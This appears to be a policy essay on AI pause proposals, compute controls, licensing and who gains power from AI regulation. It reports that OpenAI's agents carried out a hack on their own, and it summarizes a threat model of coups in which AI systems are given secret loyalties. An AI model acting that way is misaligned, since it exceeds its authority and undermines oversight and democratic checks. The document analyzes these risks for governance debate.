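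Barnett first argued that a pause would be hard to end. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe, so a government that demands proof may wait for decades. In 2011, Germany announced a three-month suspension of part of its nuclear power program, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Training also keeps getting cheaper. Any country that left the agreement could become very rich, and governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens, where the rewards are much smaller. Barnett concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He called this conclusion uncertain, and said that such a state would still be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe.

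This objection applies to both plans. PauseAI wants an indefinite pause, and Scher and colleagues expect theirs to last for decades if necessary. The objection is much weaker against a short pause, since training would have little time to become cheap.

Advocates answer that the world already controls nuclear materials without a world government. PauseAI models its proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. Countries accept inspections because they want nuclear power and do not want their neighbors to have the bomb. The inspectors have no reason to search private homes. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which countries that join may buy and use AI chips under supervision. They accept that governments could abuse this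 system, but think unrestricted development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

The nuclear example is good evidence that governments can control a technology for decades while it needs rare materials and large plants. Frontier AI training is similar now because its chips come from so few suppliers. But enriching uranium has not become three times easier every year. If AI training does, it will stop resembling nuclear technology, so the advocates need the limits on research to keep the comparison valid.

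Nuclear controls have also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and built weapons anyway, and North Korea signed it and later left. Scher and colleagues say that for superintelligence even one failure would be too many. Their treaty therefore lets members respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. The attackers would have to explain themselves publicly, limit the damage and stop once the dangerous work stopped. A few powerful states could thus bomb a data center in a country that had never signed, although this is not the world government Verdon describes.

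### Buterin's pause button

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin proposed a pause designed to be hard to abuse. He preferred to start with liability rules. If they proved too weak, he would add the ability to cut the world's available computing power "by ~90-99% for 1-2 years at a critical period", as Windows Central quotes him.

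Makers of industrial AI hardware would build in a component that lets the hardware run only if it receives new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. At least one of the three would have no military ties. Every machine would accept the same signatures, so the bodies could keep either all the machines running or none, and could not favor one company or country. Consumer devices would be exempt.

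This proposal answers Verdon's fear of a cartel better than a license does, because officials can't sell exceptions. It addresses his concern about fragility less well, because any one of the three bodies could stop nearly all industrial AI by refusing to sign, so a hostile group would need to capture only one of them. One critic called the idea naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be "a daunting task" but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI, according to Coinlive.

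The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes another plan that would restrict AI development only after a warning, a treaty under which countries would pause if their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. This would delay the burden of enforcement, but it relies on the institutes to recognize the danger in time.

Buterin and Verdon discussed slowing AI in their 2026 debate on the a16z crypto show. According to Coinlive, Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) but thought reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four. Verdon's movement wants to reach it as fast as possible.

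Unlike a long pause, a short one of the kind Buterin proposes could work without any limits on research. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, it will be nine times more efficient after two years, and a 90 percent cut in computing power would slightly more than cancel that gain. If the yearly gain is sixfold, training will be 36 times more efficient, which a 99 percent cut would cancel. But Buterin's pause would be harder on ordinary users, because his button would shut down most of the machines that run existing models, while PauseAI and MIRI would let people keep using most of those models.

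## Whether regulation or its absence concentrates more power

Safety advocates also argue that unregulated AI would concentrate power more than regulation would. Scher and colleagues make this argument for their proposed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. On the present course, they expect a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, to build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. That would leave "perhaps 1-10 individuals" in control of it. If it does what those individuals want, nobody else may be able to match their economic or military power.

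Scher and colleagues give no calculation for that number. The scenario also requires a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which they don't think companies are on track to build. They mainly fear a superintelligence that nobody controls. Their point about power matters most to readers who are more hopeful about getting a superintelligence to obey, since those readers still have to worry about the few people who would control it.

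The treaty would concentrate power too. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the rules, so that the council can act quickly. One condition they suggest for ending the halt is the creation of a globally monitored AI project. If governments allowed only that project, the result would be close to the single AI that Verdon fears, though many countries would monitor it.

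### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, explain how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over an established democracy. Even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and both can refuse. AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove this check in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on, such as military robots. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready to stage a coup.

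Forethought, which published the research, says the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Verdon's separation of AI and state would restrain only some of these people. Like many safety advocates, Davidson and colleagues want more government oversight of the leading AI projects, and audits of AI systems for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their best systems with several parties, and governments to buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, which is closer to Verdon's view.

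Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, so the argument is about what AI would make possible. A limit on training would delay the capabilities needed for a coup, but it would not reveal a secret loyalty in an existing model.

### Whether rivals and open models would prevent it

Verdon replies that no group will get far enough ahead. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wants an "adversarial equilibrium of powers" (35:00), in which nobody has to trust any one company because others can compete with it. He also doubts that a single AI could run everything. He said that even an AI chief executive would struggle to take in the information if all 10,000 employees of a company reported directly to it (1:07:09). He thinks layers of local control work better, so he expects AI to break up into smaller systems that communicate with each other.

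That is a good reason to doubt that one machine could plan a whole economy, but a weaker reason to expect that AI systems will have many owners. Armies have layers of local control and still answer to one commander. One company could likewise own thousands of small AI systems.

His hope for open models is easier to check. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. On a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag shrinking from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't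 seen, so the public tests may flatter open models. In December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Verdon wanted open models "not too far behind" in 2023, and among released models he has roughly that. The comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading companies have not released.

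The value of a lead also depends on the speed of progress. If training becomes r times more efficient each year, a developer whose methods are L months out of date needs

r^(L/12)

times as much computation to match the leader. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, a four-month lag costs a factor of 1.4. If AI did most AI research and progress became five times faster, the same four months would be worth 20 months at the earlier pace, a factor of about 6. Verdon's remedy works much better if he is right that there will be no sudden takeoff.

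Few organizations can afford to build a leading model. At 2025 prices, the chips in Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s would cost about $625 million, not including the building or electricity. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models and describes open ones as being in "perpetual catch-up". Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than ability. A student can study and modify an open model but can't pay to train its successor, so wide access depends on a few companies continuing to give their models away.

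Open models could also help a tyrant. Dwarkesh Patel made this point in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* in March 2026, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He estimates that having AI watch all 100 million security cameras in America would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. He expects that cost to fall tenfold each year. If every leading company refused to help, the government could wait a year or so and use an open model. Citizens would have the same model, but Patel doubts that this would restore the balance, because AI multiplies the power people already have and the government starts with the police and the army.

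### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government showed how much control it could exert over AI companies without an AI safety law. President Trump's order of 2 June on voluntary access to frontier models expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) explains that Fable was the public version of Mythos and that the government barred foreigners from using it. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

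Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that it was at first unclear whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Then OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and waited for approval before launching it widely in July. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). By August the administration had reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models but would not publish it. Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy was suing to obtain information about the framework.

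Adam Conner, a technology policy analyst, argues that the Trump administration has in practice created a licensing system for AI models, first in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and later in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He says a president could abuse this system by secretly letting one political party use a new model before an election while keeping it from the other, or by holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

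Verdon's argument fits much of this episode. A few companies had the most capable AI, and the government used that to decide who could have access. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that an administration that controls a company's access to revenue could demand concessions that restrict free speech. Open-weight models also have the advantage Verdon claims for them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, so an order to the developer cannot withdraw every copy.

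Verdon's claim that safety advocates frighten the public into accepting regulation fits this case less well. The administration that acted against Mythos had promised to stay out of the industry's way. It acted after Anthropic announced that the model had powerful hacking abilities, and it was already in a dispute with the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the dispute mattered more than the danger and calls the outcome "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

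The episode also supports the opposite conclusion, that a clear and limited law would restrain the government better than no law. Just Security notes that the June order could not have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt. The Commerce Department got a result similar to licensing by using export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Some people in the industry now miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). PauseAI had drawn a similar lesson from the Pentagon dispute, arguing in *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* that companies will not resist government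 pressure on their own: "That is what binding regulation is for."

Patel thinks a safety law would make the abuse easier. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that they would give a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticized the president's tariffs, or dangerous because it refused to help with surveillance. His precedent is the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting every phone record in America.

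Patel's objection is weaker against a numerical training threshold than against a rule that lets officials judge how dangerous a model is. A government can describe almost any model as a threat to national security, but it can't easily pass off a small training run as a large one. This difference holds at least until better algorithms force regulators to lower the threshold.

Even a well-written law would add to the government's power if it left existing powers in place. A president who disliked the limits of a new licensing law could go back to export controls. Conner's proposal addresses this by setting conditions that would apply whatever legal authority the executive used. The executive could temporarily restrict a model, but only with public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

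### Who would hold power under the current proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

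In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Some companies have meanwhile given outside evaluators access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

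| Proposal or arrangement | Main powers | Who holds them | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Block dangerous models | Commerce Department | Independent organizations evaluate the models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approve advanced models before release | Commerce Department | Independent organizations evaluate the models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Set safety standards, block releases, limit the growth of capabilities | Commerce Department, with its own evaluators inside companies | Most measures start after 18 months, but emergency halts start almost at once |
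| AI Kill Switch Act | Order the shutdown of a model | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies only |
| Amodei's plan | Block risky training, enforce a wait between models | Government | Outside testing and evaluators inside companies; no general pause |
| Voluntary evaluators | Inspect a company and publish findings | Private organizations | Companies can redact reports; evaluators can't stop a project |

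The three larger bills would all give power to the department that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Howard feared, since no company could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect make the administration's current practice official. The SAFE AI Act would concentrate the most authority, because the government would write the standards, test the models and decide whether to block them. It would also let officials require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", the kind of phrase that worries Patel. He would rather ban particular destructive uses of AI and pass laws against government abuse of it. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include protections for free speech, even though it is unclear whether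 weights count as speech.

The voluntary arrangements centralize power much less, but they also restrain companies less. In a September letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), safety and consumer groups complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government, not by AI companies. The choice of auditors also matters, because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a mistake or bias at METR could affect the oversight of two leading developers.

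David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Verdon made the same charge in 2023 against rules "written by the incumbents" (36:57). The proposed wait of two or three months is poor evidence for the charge, because it would mainly delay the developers with the strongest models. Their competitors, who are about four months behind on Epoch AI's measure, could use that time to catch up. The charge is more plausible for tests and paperwork, which cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new company.

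A company can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers in October. He thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than under existing law. Verdon and the safety advocates therefore share a reason to distrust laws that AI companies write, though they expect different faults in them.

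### Tyranny and loss of control

Verdon weighed the long history of tyranny against fears of AI that he said came from science fiction. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents carried out a hack on their own in July 2026, so the fear of losing control now rests on a real event as well as on science fiction. The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted to rule anyone, or that a machine takeover is more likely than a dictatorship.

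History is also a less reliable guide to tyranny than Verdon assumes. Past dictators depended on people who could disobey. Patel recalls that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 because border guards refused to shoot. If AI replaces guards like these, future tyrannies could be easier to establish and harder to end than past ones.

An AI that always obeys is less likely to escape control but more useful to a dictator. One with its own moral limits might refuse a dictator's orders, but also legitimate ones. Patel worries that a government could ban such refusals as an "autonomy risk". Such a safety rule could help a dictator even if it involved no surveillance and applied to only a few companies.

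Surveys don't show which danger is greater. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out "extremely bad", for example by causing human extinction. That description could also cover a permanent dictatorship.

Whether a rule is worth adopting depends on how much it would change each risk. Suppose, for illustration, that tyranny has a 10 percent chance and a machine takeover 1 percent, and that the two would be equally bad. A limit on training that halved the chance of a takeover, to 0.5 percent, would be worth having if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than half a percentage point. If it raised that chance by more, Verdon would be right to oppose it.
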